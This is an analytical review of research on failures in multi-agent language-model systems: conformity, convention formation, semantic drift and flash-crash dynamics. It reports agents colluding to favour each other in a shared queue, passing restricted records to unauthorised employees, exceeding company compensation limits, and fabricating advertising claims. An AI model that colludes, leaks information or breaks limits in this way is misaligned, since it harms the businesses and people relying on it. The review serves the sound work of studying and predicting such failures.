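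All 18 runs contained some duplication. Huang and colleagues report that it was worst with the middle request, where one condition produced scores of 6, 7 and 8. They argue that agents follow clear instructions well and adapt freely to vague ones, but that partial instructions cause the two approaches to clash.

Two features of the middle request offer a simpler explanation. First, as the researchers point out, it described work for two agents when three were available. The allocator was allowed to leave a worker idle but instead invented a third task that overlapped with the others. Second, the two tasks were not independent, because the pricing ideas were supposed to rest on the analysis of competitors. A worker writing about prices could not see that analysis and would have had to repeat some of it. Kim and colleagues found that splitting up dependent steps hurt teams in their crafting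 game, and the same may have happened here. Testing the effect of ambiguity would require requests that vary in vagueness but all divide naturally into three parts.

The researchers also showed the workers the user's original request in half of the runs, while in the other half the workers saw only the tasks that the allocator gave them. Duplication was consistently higher when they saw the request, presumably because each worker tried to satisfy all of it. This is among the cleanest manipulations in the paper because the roles, prompts and requests stayed the same.

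There was no single-agent baseline, though one agent writing the whole report would have little reason to repeat itself. Much of the failure should be visible without running the team. The allocator acts first and receives input only from the user, so testing it alone would show whether it invents work for a third worker. Measuring the effect of showing workers the request requires giving one worker both an assigned task and the full request.

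### Meaning lost from one agent to the next

Agents can also fail because they see too little information, not only because they see too much. Huang and colleagues gave a technical report on a product to an agent playing an engineer. The engineer summarized it for an advertising designer, who wrote a draft for a product manager. Neither the designer nor the manager saw the original report. GPT-5 compared the final advertisement with the report on a scale where 1 means complete accuracy and 9 or 10 means invented claims. Across five products, with three runs each, the average scores ranged from 5.67 to 7.33.

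The researchers recorded 61 distortions, of which 32 were omissions, 24 were exaggerations, and five were misrepresentations or fabrications. In one case, the report on a phone warned that its 10x digital zoom lost quality and warned against using the phone at the beach or in a pool. The advertisement promised zoom "without losing quality" and recommended the phone to adventurers.

Huang and colleagues call this semantic drift and describe it as errors building up along the chain. But in the phone example, they say the engineer's report was accurate, the designer introduced the false claims, and the manager polished them. The designer, whose job was to write advertising, did nearly all the damage. A single agent asked to turn the technical report into an advertisement might have exaggerated just as much, and without that baseline the scores are not enough to establish that the handoffs were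 responsible. How the agents were connected does explain why the manager missed the errors, since it had nothing to check them against.

Ma and colleagues measured a similar loss at each step. In their sales workflow, a finance manager says in a meeting that he is personally inclined to support an 18% discount, which the pricing committee has not approved. Agents summarise the meeting, update the customer database, prepare a forecast and write to the customer. In 38 of 150 runs, the final email misstated whether the company had approved the discount or submitted it for approval.

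The database step was the main source of this error. The first summary misstated the status of the decision in 2.1% of runs, while the database entry misstated it in 28.7%, after which the rate stayed between 22% and 25% until the email. A status field may have forced the agent to choose a category when none of them meant "one manager likes the idea". Reid and colleagues' travel form prevented a mistake because its empty field stopped the booking, but a field that always gets filled in could turn a vague statement into a false one.

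Later steps also corrected some errors. Incorrect information appeared during a handoff in 96 runs, and in 60 of them it never reached the customer. To measure how often an agent corrects such errors, a peer-response test could give it a faulty summary and any sources it would normally have.

### A baseline that removed more than the other agents

Huang and colleagues did run a single-agent baseline for another risk, failing to ask the user what an ambiguous request means. They tested four such requests, including one to visit "Springfield", a name shared by many American cities, and one for a trade order for 100 Apple shares that doesn't say whether to buy or sell. They report that GPT-4o on its own dealt with the ambiguity every time, while pipelines built from the same model went ahead without asking in every run. They conclude that being part of a multi-agent system seems to suppress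 the model's ability to ask.

This does not follow, because the baseline removed the agent's instructions along with the other agents. The first agent in the travel pipeline was told to produce an itinerary, but the model on its own was not. That agent failed before it received any message from another agent, so it would presumably have failed alone with the same instructions. The baseline was also scored somewhat generously. Asked to invest $1,000 in "ARK Fund", GPT-4o said that it could not give personal financial advice, listed several of the company's funds and explained how to choose a broker, but it did not really ask for clarification.

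A fair baseline would keep the agent's role and tell it, truthfully, that it was working alone. If it still guessed, the instructions would be at fault, but if it asked instead, the presence of other agents would be the likely cause of the guessing, perhaps because each agent expects another to resolve the ambiguity. The four experiments above do not include this baseline either.

### Rules that no single agent breaks

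In two of the workflows in Ma and colleagues, as in the school's lunch order, each agent's action looks acceptable but the total does not. In the first, five agents in different service departments deal with the same customer, and each can pay a small amount of compensation. The company also limits the total for each customer, and the payments exceeded that limit in 47 of 60 runs. The agents could look up earlier payments, but they checked less often and paid more when the researchers put them under stronger pressure to perform.

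In the second, an employee asks for information through one agent, which passes the question to a specialist agent with access to restricted records. In 70 of 90 runs, the employee received information they had no right to see. The specialist could have asked what the employee was allowed to see but never did. The first agent did little to prevent the leaks, passing on 70 of the specialist's 73 improper disclosures.

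Ma and colleagues count a run as an interaction failure if the record shows that a point of contact between agents contributed to breaking a company rule, whether or not the failure disappears when one agent does all the work. For one workflow, however, in which agents bid for the job of reviewing a contract, they also had each model review contracts alone, 90 times in total, to learn what it could do. The workflow sent the contract to a reviewer that lacked the necessary policy documents in 149 of 240 runs, and the decisive flaw in the contract was less likely to be found in those runs.

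Both the compensation and the disclosure failures look predictable from peer-response tests and a diagram of the workflow. If we know how often a service agent checks for earlier payments before making its own, and how large its payments are, we can estimate the total mostly by arithmetic. To predict the disclosures, we would only need to send the specialist a request from the intermediary agent and see whether the specialist asks who wants the information.

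### Which remedies worked

Huang and colleagues conclude that warnings in the prompt, even warnings against collusion, are often not enough. Their pricing experiment does not test this, because none of its three prompts contained such a warning. The medical pipeline supports the conclusion better, because the note that authorities can be wrong prevented no errors.

Another experiment supports a milder version of the claim. Five agents share a server that can supply 20 units of computing power per round, and each may request between 2 and 8. If the requests add up to more than 20, each agent receives

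request × (20 / total requests)²

If everyone asks for 4, everyone gets 4, but if everyone asks for 8, the total is 40 and everyone gets only 8 × (1/2)² = 2. The agents saw the effects of this rule after every round. Telling them to prioritize staying within the limit over their own results reduced the waste but did not eliminate it.

Changing the rules had a clearer effect in an experiment with a queue. Three agents each needed 10 hours on a shared processor and could afford to finish only at a low price, which was available for 20 hours. An agent that had just finished a stage of its work could move another agent to the front of the queue. When this was free, the first and third agents tended to favour each other and use up all the cheap hours, so the second could not finish. When each use cost $80, the alliance broke down after one exchange and there were fewer failures of this kind.

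In one experiment, three agents with conflicting cultural commitments had to plan a festival, and a fourth summarised each round. When the fourth agent only summarised, one of three runs reached the threshold for agreement. When its prompt also told it to propose compromises, all three did, usually within a few rounds. But this agent also scored how close the group was to agreement, so in the second condition it was grading its own mediation. An independent judge might have found a smaller improvement.

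Ma and colleagues tested remedies more systematically. One language model diagnosed failures from the records, a second changed the workflow, and a third reviewed the change. For the restricted records, the repaired system automatically passed the employee's permissions along with the question. For the incident reports, it checked the evidence independently before anything became official. In 100 new runs across the five workflows, the original failures occurred three times, all in the sales workflow.

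All the retests used one model. Before the repairs, the rate of improper disclosure ranged from 11% to 100% across models, so the same fix might work better or worse with another model. New audits of the repaired systems also turned up 30 findings unrelated to the failures that the repairs targeted. Still, changing what passed between the agents while keeping the same models removed the target failure in nearly every run, which is good evidence that many of these were interaction failures.

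### Traits of the model or effects of the arrangement

One objection to calling deference and conformity interaction failures is that they are traits of the model. A model that gives way to a confident superior will do so in any company, and a sufficiently good test of that model alone will find it. The figures from Ma and colleagues give this some support. With the powerful vice-president making the claim, Grok 4.20 blamed the supplier in 67% of runs and DeepSeek V3.2 in 50%, while GPT-5.6 Terra and Kimi K2.6 never did. (Each figure comes from only 12 runs.)

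Huang and colleagues found a similar contrast in a simulated warehouse, where a packing agent lost points while it waited for a slower agent to fetch items. The packer abandoned its role and fetched items itself in 9 of 10 runs with Gemini 2.5 Flash, but never with GPT-4o-mini. The two agents could not exchange messages, so the model must account for much of the difference.

However, these traits are narrow. Ma and colleagues found that no model was safest across all five workflows, and a model's rank in one workflow only weakly predicted its rank in another (an average correlation of 0.36). Kimi K2.6 never wrongly blamed the supplier, but it exceeded the compensation limit in all six runs. To choose a safe model for a particular system, developers would have to test it in the situations that system creates.

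The consequences of an agent's trait also depend on who speaks first and who hears whom. Suppose three agents have to date a vase for a museum. One is an expert who is right 90% of the time when asked alone, and the other two are each right 60% of the time. They speak in turn, and the second and third always agree with the first. The group is right 90% of the time if the expert speaks first and 60% of the time if one of the others does. If the same agents instead write down their answers before seeing anyone else's, and a rule picks the expert's answer, their habit of agreeing does no harm.

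This reply seems right, and the smartphone debate supports it: the moderator's readiness to follow a majority was harmful with seven analysts and helpful with seven engineers. But the reply does not show that the outcome is unpredictable. Someone who knew the speaking order and had measured the three agents' accuracy and tendency to agree could have worked out the result for the vase before any of them spoke. Huang and colleagues did not try to make such predictions, so their experiments are weak evidence that peer-response tests and a diagram of the wiring would fail.

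The medical pipeline would be a good place to start, because the biased doctor always spoke after the agent that gave the guideline recommendation, and Huang and colleagues did not vary the order. Testing the last two agents on saved messages in both orders would predict whether the guidelines do better when they come last. Ten runs of the reordered pipeline would then test that prediction.

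## Large groups of agents, and predicting them from one agent's response to its peers

A single choice can spread through a large population even when most of its agents never interact with one another. The best-known evidence is *Emergent social conventions and collective bias in LLM populations* (Ashery, Aiello and Baronchelli, 2025), in which groups of agents play the *naming game*. At each step, two randomly chosen agents each pick a letter from the same list. Both gain 100 points if the letters match and lose 50 if they don't. Each agent sees a record of its own last five rounds, including its partners' picks.

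The instructions don't mention a wider population or reward population-wide agreement. The prompt describes a game between "Player 1" and "Player 2", so an agent cannot tell that its partner keeps changing. The researchers shuffled the list of letters for every agent in every round so that its order would not consistently favor any letter.

The experiments used groups of 24 agents and four models: Llama 2 70B Chat, Llama 3 70B, Llama 3.1 70B and Claude 3.5 Sonnet. All the agents in a group ran the same model and chose from ten letters. Groups of every model came to use a single letter, and all but the Llama 2 groups did so within about 15 rounds of play across the population. Llama 3 groups of up to 200 agents also settled on one letter, as did groups that chose from all 26 letters.

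### A group bias that solo tests missed

Agreeing on a letter is harmless, but the groups did not settle on letters at random. With the full alphabet, Llama 3 groups settled on "A", which single agents already preferred. To test whether a group preference could arise when single agents had none, Ashery and colleagues cut the list to Q and M. They asked agents with empty memories to choose, thousands of times per model, and then ran 40 groups of each model.

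| Model | Solo picks of M | Groups that settled on M |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 70B | 48.7% | 40 of 40 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 50.8% | 40 of 40 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 50.2% | 26 of 40 |
| Llama 2 70B Chat | 50.1% | 36 of 40 |

None of the solo figures differs significantly from 50%. The Llama groups were clearly biased, but the evidence for Claude is weaker, because a fair coin would produce a split at least as uneven as 26 to 14 about 8% of the time. The effect also depended on the pair of options. Llama 3 groups chose X over Y and Alice over Bob in every run, but they chose F over J in only 24 of 40 runs, which Ashery and colleagues also count as a bias.

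The bias came from how agents reacted to their first few rounds. After one round, a Llama 3.1 agent almost always kept a letter that had matched and switched if it had not, whichever letter it was. After two failed rounds, agents favored M. An agent that had played M against Q and then Q against M chose M next 85% of the time, while one that had played Q against M and then M against Q chose Q only 45% of the time. Averaged over the likely memories, an agent had a 56% chance of choosing M in the third round. Each success with M then made agents more likely to choose it in later rounds.

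Ashery and colleagues found the cause of the collective bias with a peer-response test: they gave one agent different memories and recorded its choices. Their conclusion that the bias is "not easily deducible from analyzing isolated agents" is right if analysing an agent means giving it a solo test, in which it chooses with an empty memory.

That test has to cover enough rounds. After a single round, the same Llama 3.1 agent chose M 48.7% of the time, which gave no reason to expect M to win. Ashery and colleagues point out that the forecast also depends on how often each memory comes up during play, so it requires simulating the group or calculating how its choices change over time.

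The simulation can run without a live language model. *Network topology shapes consensus and vulnerability in LLM populations* (2026) studies the two-name game with agents that are tables of probabilities, measured from four language models, with an entry for each possible memory. The paper reports that these agents closely reproduce simulations with the models themselves. Measuring the tables is feasible because two letters and five remembered rounds give only 4⁵ = 1,024 full memories, whereas ten letters would give 100⁵, or ten billion.

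### How many committed agents can overturn a convention

Once a group had settled on a letter, it kept using it, with one exception described below. Ashery and colleagues then added agents that always played the other letter and looked for the *critical mass*, the smallest number of these agents that would convert everyone else.

| Model | Group size | Agents needed to replace M | Agents needed to replace Q |
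|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 70B | 48 | 6 (12.5%) | 1 (2%) |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 24 | 10 (42%) | 0 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 24 | 5 (21%) | 5 (21%) |
| Llama 2 70B Chat | 24 | 16 (67%) | 11 (46%) |

The figure is zero for Llama 3.1 groups that started in full agreement on Q because they drifted to M without any committed agents. At 67%, the committed agents were a majority. The 2% figure is the most alarming for anyone worried about a few hostile agents, but it can't be compared directly with the rest. It comes from three runs with agents that remembered only three rounds, while the other models had ten runs and a memory of five rounds. Still, within each of the three Llama models, the letter that groups favoured took more committed agents to displace. Claude, which had shown the least bias, needed the same number for either letter.

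### Replication and criticism in 2026

Bin Tareaf (2026), in *Benchmarking large language model agent societies against human behavioural distributions*, ran a similar game with twelve open-weight models, most of them much smaller than those above. Ten formed conventions in at least 90% of runs, while Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen1.5-7B never did. These results were sensitive to wording. Llama 3.1 8B always formed a convention when given a self-interested persona. Presenting the persona as a table instead of a sentence lowered Phi-3's rate from 90% to zero.

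Human groups in a similar laboratory game switched when the committed minority reached 21–25%. Bin Tareaf estimated this critical mass at 20% for two models, 30% for two and 40% for three. In two other models, even 40% was not enough. Each estimate is the smallest tested fraction that converted the group in at least half of runs. The tested fractions appear to have been ten points apart, so the true threshold for the models at 30% could fall within the human range.

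A more basic objection is that the models may have read about these experiments. Barrie and Törnberg, cited by Bin Tareaf, argue that an apparently emergent convention looks the same as a model reproducing a published result. Ashery and colleagues had partly anticipated this. They rewrote the prompts and replaced the letters with random strings between which single agents showed no preference, and groups still favoured one string. Memorising a study might explain why agents copy their partners after a mismatch, but it could hardly explain why groups prefer one random string to another.

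Bin Tareaf also found a flaw in his own set-up. Every agent saw the names in the same order, so the agents could coordinate by picking the same position. When he gave each agent its own order, seven of eight models still agreed in every run, though they took 1.5 to 2.6 times as long. The original experiment had already shuffled its lists. Even with shuffled lists, his agents agreed at least twice as fast as in a standard mathematical model of the game where no name has an advantage, so a shared preference for certain names probably helped them agree. That would also fit the ten-letter results for Llama 3 and 3.1, whose single agents did have preferences.

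Chance also affects what a group settles on. *When Is Collective Intelligence a Lottery?* (2026) studies a naming game without rewards and finds that agents that adapt more strongly to one another agree on a name faster, but that a weak bias then has less influence over which name they choose.

### Reducing an agent to a curve

A single curve of an agent's response to its peers may be enough to describe it, without an unwieldy table of 1,024 memories, if the agent has no memory and sees only how many peers support each of two options. De Marzo, Castellano and Garcia (2024), in *AI agents can coordinate beyond human scale*, measured such curves for ten models, including members of the GPT, Claude and Llama families. Each agent saw a list of all the other agents, under random names, with the option each supported, and replied with its own choice. The options were arbitrary letters, so the agent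 had no reason to prefer either.

Let *m* be the first option's lead, meaning its share of supporters minus the other option's share. If 55 of 100 agents support it, m = 0.55 − 0.45 = 0.1. The probability that an agent chooses the first option was close to

P(m) = ½ [1 + tanh(b × m)]

for every model except GPT-3.5 Turbo. The function tanh rises in an S-shape from −1 to 1 and passes through zero. The number *b*, which De Marzo and colleagues call the majority force and write as β, measures how strongly an agent follows the majority. At b = 0 it chooses at random, and at very high values it nearly always joins the larger side. Physicists use the same formula for a simple magnet, in which each atom tends to line up with the average of the others.

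To get from one agent to a group, suppose that every agent sees the current lead and then they all choose at once. In a large group, the share choosing the first option will be close to P(m), and the new lead is that share minus the rest:

m(next) = P(m) − [1 − P(m)] = tanh(b × m)

*Emergence of Biased Consensus in Multi-Agent LLM Debates* (2026) applies an equation of this form to debates. In the simulations by De Marzo and colleagues, agents updated one at a time, which makes the path smoother but doesn't change the resting points.

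### Two agents that look identical alone

An agent with b = 0.5 and an agent with b = 2 both choose the first option exactly half the time when asked alone, because with no peers to follow, m = 0. No number of solo trials would tell them apart. Suppose each agent is copied to form its own large group, and both groups start with a lead of 0.1.

| Round | b = 0.5 | b = 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Start | 0.10 | 0.10 |
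| 1 | 0.05 | 0.20 |
| 2 | 0.02 | 0.38 |
| 3 | 0.01 | 0.64 |
| 4 | 0.01 | 0.85 |
| 5 | 0.00 | 0.94 |
| Eventually | 0 | 0.96 |

The first group returns to an even split. In the second, 98% of agents end up on the same side because 55% happened to start there.

The tipping point is b = 1. When m is small, tanh(b × m) is almost equal to b × m, so each round multiplies a small lead by about b. The lead shrinks if b is below 1, and if b is above 1 it grows until the tanh curve flattens out.

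A peer-response test with a hundred queries to each agent would almost certainly distinguish the two. If they are shown 100 peers, 75 of whom support the first option (m = 0.5), the agent with b = 0.5 will choose that option 62% of the time and the agent with b = 2 will choose it 88% of the time.

Close to the tipping point, the test needs many more queries. The same question gives 72% with b = 0.95 and 74% with b = 1.05, so telling the two agents apart reliably would take several thousand queries to each. Yet a group with b = 0.95 would go back to an even split, while a group with b = 1.05 would settle at a lead of about 0.37, or roughly 68 against 32.

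The same curve can show why a committed minority must reach a certain size to flip the group. Suppose a share *c* of the group always picks the second option, and the rest respond as before. Then m(next) = (1 − c) × tanh(b × m) − c. If everyone else starts on the first option, a group with b = 2 keeps its majority until c reaches about 16%, after which the whole group flips. With b = 3, the threshold is about 24%. These figures are illustrative and do not apply to the naming game, where agents respond to their memories rather than to a count of the whole group.

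### The measured strengths

De Marzo and colleagues found that b depended on the model and the size of the group. For most models, b fell once the group was large enough. They plot the fitted values, but also give a rule that readers can use to calculate one value per model.

The rule comes from asking when a group will reach complete agreement. At b = 2 and a lead of 0.96, a group of 50 has one dissenter on average, who will soon switch by chance. A group of 1,000 has about 21, who are very unlikely to all switch at once. The researchers calculate that a group reaches full agreement quickly only if b is above about ½ ln N, where N is the size of the group and ln is the natural logarithm. A model's *critical group size* is the size at which its b falls to ½ ln N.

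| Model | Critical group size | b at that size |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 70B | about 30 | 1.7 |
| GPT-4o | about 80 | 2.2 |
| GPT-4 Turbo | about 1,000 | 3.5 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | over 1,000 | over 3.5 at 1,000 agents |

In full simulations with 50 agents, groups running Claude 3 Opus or GPT-4 Turbo agreed completely in all 20 runs, while groups running GPT-3.5 Turbo or Claude 3 Haiku never did. Llama 3 70B came close but did not reach full agreement in the time allowed, as expected for a group larger than 30. The curve, measured one agent at a time, therefore correctly predicted which groups would agree completely.

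The critical group size rose steeply with the models' scores on standard ability tests. These models all date from 2024 or earlier. If the trend has continued, current models could lock into an arbitrary choice in far larger groups.

The fall in b with group size might only mean that models struggle to identify a narrow majority in a long list. When asked directly which letter was more frequent in nearly balanced lists of 501 letters, GPT-3.5 Turbo was right 80% of the time and GPT-4 Turbo 75%, even though GPT-3.5 Turbo barely followed majorities in the social version. Inability to count therefore can't explain the differences between models, though a model may count less carefully when it isn't asked to count.

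### When agents lean one way

The worked example assumed that agents have no preference between the options, which is rare outside experiments that use arbitrary letters as options. When De Marzo and colleagues named the options "yes" and "no", the models strongly preferred "yes". *Conformity Generates Collective Misalignment in AI Agents Societies* (2026) adds a bias *h* to the curve, so a group at rest satisfies m = tanh[b × (m + h)]. If b is large enough and h small enough, a group's majority can stay for a long time on the side its members would individually reject.

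For example, let b = 2 and h = −0.1, a slight leaning towards the second option. Alone, such an agent picks the first option 40% of the time. But a group that starts with a lead of more than about 0.2 for the first option moves further towards it and settles at a lead of 0.93, with more than 96% of agents supporting it. A group that starts below 0.2 ends up favouring the second option. A solo test would therefore predict the wrong outcome for every group that starts above 0.2. If the second option were the safe one, each agent in such a group would pass a test of its preferences while the group went on choosing the unsafe one.

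### What the method leaves out

The calculation treats b as fixed, but in practice it changes with group size and sometimes with wording. Two of the five prompts that De Marzo and colleagues tried with Llama 3 70B gave a curve that the tanh formula did not describe well, though GPT-4 Turbo was stable. *Microscopic dynamics of consensus formation in multi-agent LLM Naming Games* (2026) models a listener with two error rates, for rejecting a word it already knows and for accepting a word it doesn't. It warns that any choice of wording can bias the listener. It also cites a parallel study in which rewording changed the measured values but left the group's behaviour broadly similar. That finding is reassuring only for groups far from a tipping point, because near one a small change in those values could change the group's behaviour.

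The curve also assumes that every agent hears every other agent. Itkin (2026), in *Poor Man's Agentic Modeling*, argues that this assumption matters most when replacing agents with fitted curves. If all agents react to the same overall figure, the prediction improves as the group grows, because random variation averages out. But if each reacts to its own neighbours, the error can persist or grow. For example, suppose that half the agents with b = 2 see a lead of 0 and half see a lead of 0.8. Their average response is 0.46, but the formula gives 0.66 for the average lead of 0.4.

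Baumann and Starnini found that simulated social media users responded more strongly to the same fraction of contacts sharing a post when they had more contacts. Replacing the full measurements with an averaged curve that used only this fraction made the forecasts worse. For three of the four posts, the averaged curve predicted that the post would take off from too small a start, especially on networks where a few accounts have very many contacts.

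For the fourth post, on the right to own a gun, the error was in the opposite direction on a sparse network. An agent with three contacts, one of whom had shared the post, passed it on 82% of the time, compared with at most 23% for the other posts. In the simulation, the post jumped from 1.6% of agents to about 73%, which the averaged curve did not predict. Baumann and Starnini show that the size of the error depends on the agents' responses as well as on the network, so knowing the network alone would not have been enough to correct these forecasts.

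Memory and richer choices are harder to add. An agent that remembers its earlier rounds can respond differently to the same lead, as the naming game showed, so a table has to replace the curve. An agent that reads its peers' arguments does not respond to a count, so two groups with the same seven-to-three split could move it by different amounts, depending on what the seven wrote.

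## Flash crashes in markets, and simulations with language model traders

Traders in a financial market affect one another mainly through a few public numbers, such as the latest price and trading volume. A researcher can show those numbers to a single agent and record its response, which is much easier than anticipating every argument that another agent might write. Markets also provide a well-documented failure among automated programs that predates language model agents. In the Flash Crash of 6 May 2010, American share prices plunged and then largely recovered within about half an hour.

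### The crash of 6 May 2010

*Findings Regarding the Market Events of May 6, 2010* (2010) is the official account by the staffs of two American regulators, the Commodity Futures Trading Commission (CFTC) and the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC). Worries about European debt had already unsettled the market that day, and buyers were becoming scarce. At 2:32 p.m. in New York, a mutual fund company began selling 75,000 E-mini contracts, worth about $4.1 billion, to protect itself against losses on shares it owned. An E-mini is a contract whose value follows the S&P 500, an index of large American companies. The company's program was set to sell 9% of the volume traded in the previous minute, regardless of price or time.

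Many of the first buyers were *high-frequency traders*, firms whose programs trade many times a minute but rarely hold much. They soon began to sell what they had bought, often to one another, which the regulators' staff compared to a game of hot potato. According to the official report, as quoted in FOW's *Big E-Mini trade on a bad day caused flash crash, say regulators*, these firms traded more than 27,000 contracts in 14 seconds, about half of all trading in that time, but together ended up with only about 200 more than before.

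By 2:45:28, the program had sold about 35,000 contracts in 13 minutes, and the buy orders waiting in the market had shrunk to less than 1% of their morning level. An automatic safeguard at the exchange then stopped trading for five seconds. When trading resumed, prices steadied, and by 3:08 the E-mini was nearly back to its earlier level.

The trouble lasted longer in individual shares. Many small investors had placed *stop-loss orders*, which are instructions to sell if a price falls to a set level, and there were few buyers when these orders took effect. Between 2:40 and 3:00, more than 20,000 trades in over 300 securities took place at prices at least 60% above or below their 2:40 levels.

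### A loop through the trading volume

The sell program sold faster when trading volume rose, on the assumption that the market could then absorb more sales. But volume also rises when high-frequency traders sell contracts to one another, even though no new buyer wants to keep them.

A simplified calculation shows how strong this effect could be. Suppose that other traders exchange B contracts a minute, and that each contract the program sells changes hands *k* more times among fast traders before someone keeps it. If V is the volume in one minute, then

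V(next) = B + 0.09 × (1 + k) × V

If B is 10,000 and there are no resales, the volume settles at about 11,000 and the program sells about 1,000 contracts a minute. With five resales it sells nearly 2,000 a minute, and with nine it sells 9,000. Beyond about ten resales, the volume never settles and the program sells faster every minute. This is a tipping point like the one in groups that follow a majority. These numbers are invented, but Kyle argues in the slides *High Frequency Trading and the Flash Crash* that the extra volume in the real event also made the program sell faster and probably increased its effect on the price.

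No single firm's program contained this loop. One program had the 9% rule, and others quickly resold what they bought. Someone who read only the sell program could have noticed that it ignored the price, which looks like a fault in itself. But the damage depended on how often other firms would resell the contracts and on how many buyers remained who would hold them.

### Disputes over the cause

In some press reports, such as CNNMoney's *Trading program sparked May 'flash crash'* (2010), the sell program was the trigger. CME Group, which owns the exchange where E-minis trade, disagreed. In a reply quoted in *CME Questions SEC-CFTC Flash Crash Conclusions* (2010), it noted that 75,000 contracts were only 1.3% of the 5.7 million traded that day. This comparison is weak because the sale took minutes, not the whole day. CME also put the sale at less than 9% of the volume while it was under way,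 but much of that volume came from fast traders passing contracts among themselves.

*The Flash Crash* (Kirilenko, Kyle and colleagues, 2017) provides a better comparison, using records of every E-mini trade on 6 May and the three days before it, from over 15,000 accounts. While prices were falling, investors building up large selling positions sold about 34,000 more contracts than investors building up large buying positions bought. The 16 most active fast-trading accounts never held more than about 4,000 contracts between them, and the slower middlemen never held more than 1,500, so neither group could have absorbed the difference. Kyle concludes in his slides that the fast traders' holdings were too small to have caused or prevented the crash.

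Shortly before the pause, the fast traders sold about 2,000 contracts they had bought earlier, as prices dropped sharply. According to most later accounts, fast trading worsened a fall that other selling had started.

The role of the 75,000-contract sale is less settled. Kirilenko and colleagues list several other lines of research. One found signs of abnormal order flow in the hours before the crash. Another suggests that the usual link between E-mini prices and a fund tracking the same index may have broken down. The data company Nanex argued that the seller only posted offers and waited for buyers, though a later study found that half of the seller's orders were to sell immediately at the going price. In *Crash Cart*, a statement he made as a CFTC commissioner, Chilton (2010) concluded that "there was no one culprit".

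Kirilenko and colleagues measured how the fast traders' holdings moved with prices, second by second, over the three ordinary days before the crash. They found no significant change in this pattern while prices fell on 6 May, although the slower middlemen did behave differently. Scott O'Malia, another commissioner, made a similar remark, reported by Opalesque: "The algorithms operated as programmed". Watching the fast programs on the three earlier days would have given a fairly accurate picture of how they behaved in the crash, but would not have warned that it was coming.

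### Knight Capital and tightly coupled systems

Unlike the earlier failure, the one at the American trading firm Knight Capital on 1 August 2012 began inside a single firm. Staff had installed new software on only seven of eight servers. On the eighth, a signal meant for the new software switched on old code, which sent a flood of unintended orders. The firm lost more than $400 million in about 45 minutes. The orders moved the prices of many shares, but a proper check of the firm's servers would have found the fault without any knowledge of other firms' programs.

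The sociologist Charles Perrow's *Normal Accidents* (1984) describes two features of systems that make accidents hard to avoid. In a system with *complex interactions*, parts affect one another in ways the designers did not plan and the operators cannot easily see. In a *tightly coupled* system, each step follows the last so quickly, and with so little slack, that nobody can step in before a fault spreads. A nuclear power plant has both features. A university has complex interactions but is not tightly coupled, because its departments can usually wait a week while someone fixes a problem. Perrow called accidents in systems with both features "normal" because they follow from how the system is built, even if they are rare.

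The E-mini market had both features, and the five-second pause briefly loosened the coupling. It gave buyers time to arrive without changing any of the trading programs. Prices then reversed direction, as one would expect if the crash was an interaction failure, though a single event can't show what would have happened without the pause.

### How far the analogy goes

The Flash Crash interests people who study groups of AI agents because each firm could read its own program, which was ordinary code and far easier to understand than a neural network. If fully understanding each program separately would not have revealed the risk of a crash, then fully analyzing each agent's weights separately might miss similar failures.

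The example does not support the stronger claim that such failures are unpredictable. The firms did not know about one another's programs, and nobody had all of them at once, so nobody tried to work out what they would do together. Once the regulators' staff had the trading records, they reconstructed the sequence in under five months.

Language model agents resemble the trading programs of 2010 in several ways. Many read the same news, they can act before a person has time to review the decision, and each agent's action changes what the others see next. They may also be more alike than the 2010 programs were, and much more so if they run the same language model with similar instructions. *AI-Driven Alpha Decay* (Meng and Chen, 2026) attributes the 2010 crash to "homogeneous algorithmic systems" that followed similar strategies, but this seems inconsistent with the trading records, which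 show a loop between dissimilar programs. One sold regardless of price, and others avoided holding anything for long.

Teams of language model agents also differ from automated markets in important ways. A language model may take minutes to make a decision that a high-frequency trading program makes in a fraction of a millisecond. It can read a news report and decline to act until someone confirms it. Most agent teams also lack anything like a market's buyers, who return when shares become cheap, so if two coding agents break a program, nothing outside the team moves it back towards a working version.

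### Measuring three models one at a time

*Trading Agents or Market Crashers?* (Wang and Saxena, 2026) examines whether language model traders could cause or deepen a flash crash. Its framework, FARSIGHT, includes a review of 15 published trading agent designs and a two-stage experiment. Wang and Saxena first measured the decisions of single models, then put hundreds of simulated agents that decided in the same way into one market.

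The three models were GPT-5.6 Luna, DeepSeek V4 Flash and Gemini 3.5 Flash. Each model received each of 108 market situations three times. A situation described the recent price of a stock and an account holding 300 shares, which the agent either had just bought or was holding at a 3% loss. The price had changed by between −6% and +6% in the last five minutes. Half of the situations included an unsourced report that the SEC was investigating the company's accounts. The model replied with an order to buy, sell or hold.

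All three models sold on the report. Luna did so in 77% of cases and the other two in every case, and they sold all or nearly all of the shares. Without the report, the models differed:

- Luna never traded.
- DeepSeek sold in 89% of cases when the price had fallen 6% and its shares were already at a loss.
- Gemini often bought after a fall if it had just acquired its shares, but sometimes sold if they were at a loss.

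The situations with a steady price and a headline are solo tests, while those with a falling price are peer-response tests, because an agent in a market sees other traders' sales as a lower price. The researchers could therefore use nine numbers to cover most of the signals an agent might get from its peers.

### From one agent to four hundred

The simulated market trades one stock for an hour, in steps of one second. The stock's true value is always $100. Each second, the price moves in proportion to the difference between shares bought and shares sold, plus a little random noise. Other traders, called value traders, buy 80 shares a second for every dollar the price is below $100. When the price has recently been volatile, it becomes up to five times more sensitive to orders, as happened in 2010.

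Much of the outcome follows from arithmetic. If someone steadily sells *s* shares a second, the price stops falling once it is down *s*/80 dollars, because value traders are then buying just as fast. Wang and Saxena's smaller test shock sells 120,000 shares over ten minutes, or 200 a second, so the price should fall by $2.50. In the simulation it fell by 2.6%. The larger shock sells 220,000 shares in five minutes, so the price should fall by $9.17, and in the simulation it fell by 9.2%.

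The same calculation is roughly right for the agents. Each decides once every four minutes, which is how long the popular open-source system TradingAgents took per decision. The false report reaches 14 in 15 of the 400 agents. If those agents each sell 300 shares within four minutes, they sell about 467 shares a second, and the price should fall by about $5.80. In the simulation it fell by 9.6%. The agents' orders arrive unevenly, in blocks of 300 shares, just when the price has become more sensitive, which probably explains most of the difference.

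This table shows the average deepest fall in the price, over 50 runs of each combination.

| Agents in the market | False headline | Smaller sale | 2010-sized crash |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.1% | 2.6% | 9.2% |
| 400 Luna | 9.6% | 2.6% | 9.2% |
| 400 DeepSeek | 9.6% | 6.7% | 17.3% |
| 400 Gemini | 9.5% | 4.6% | 10.8% |

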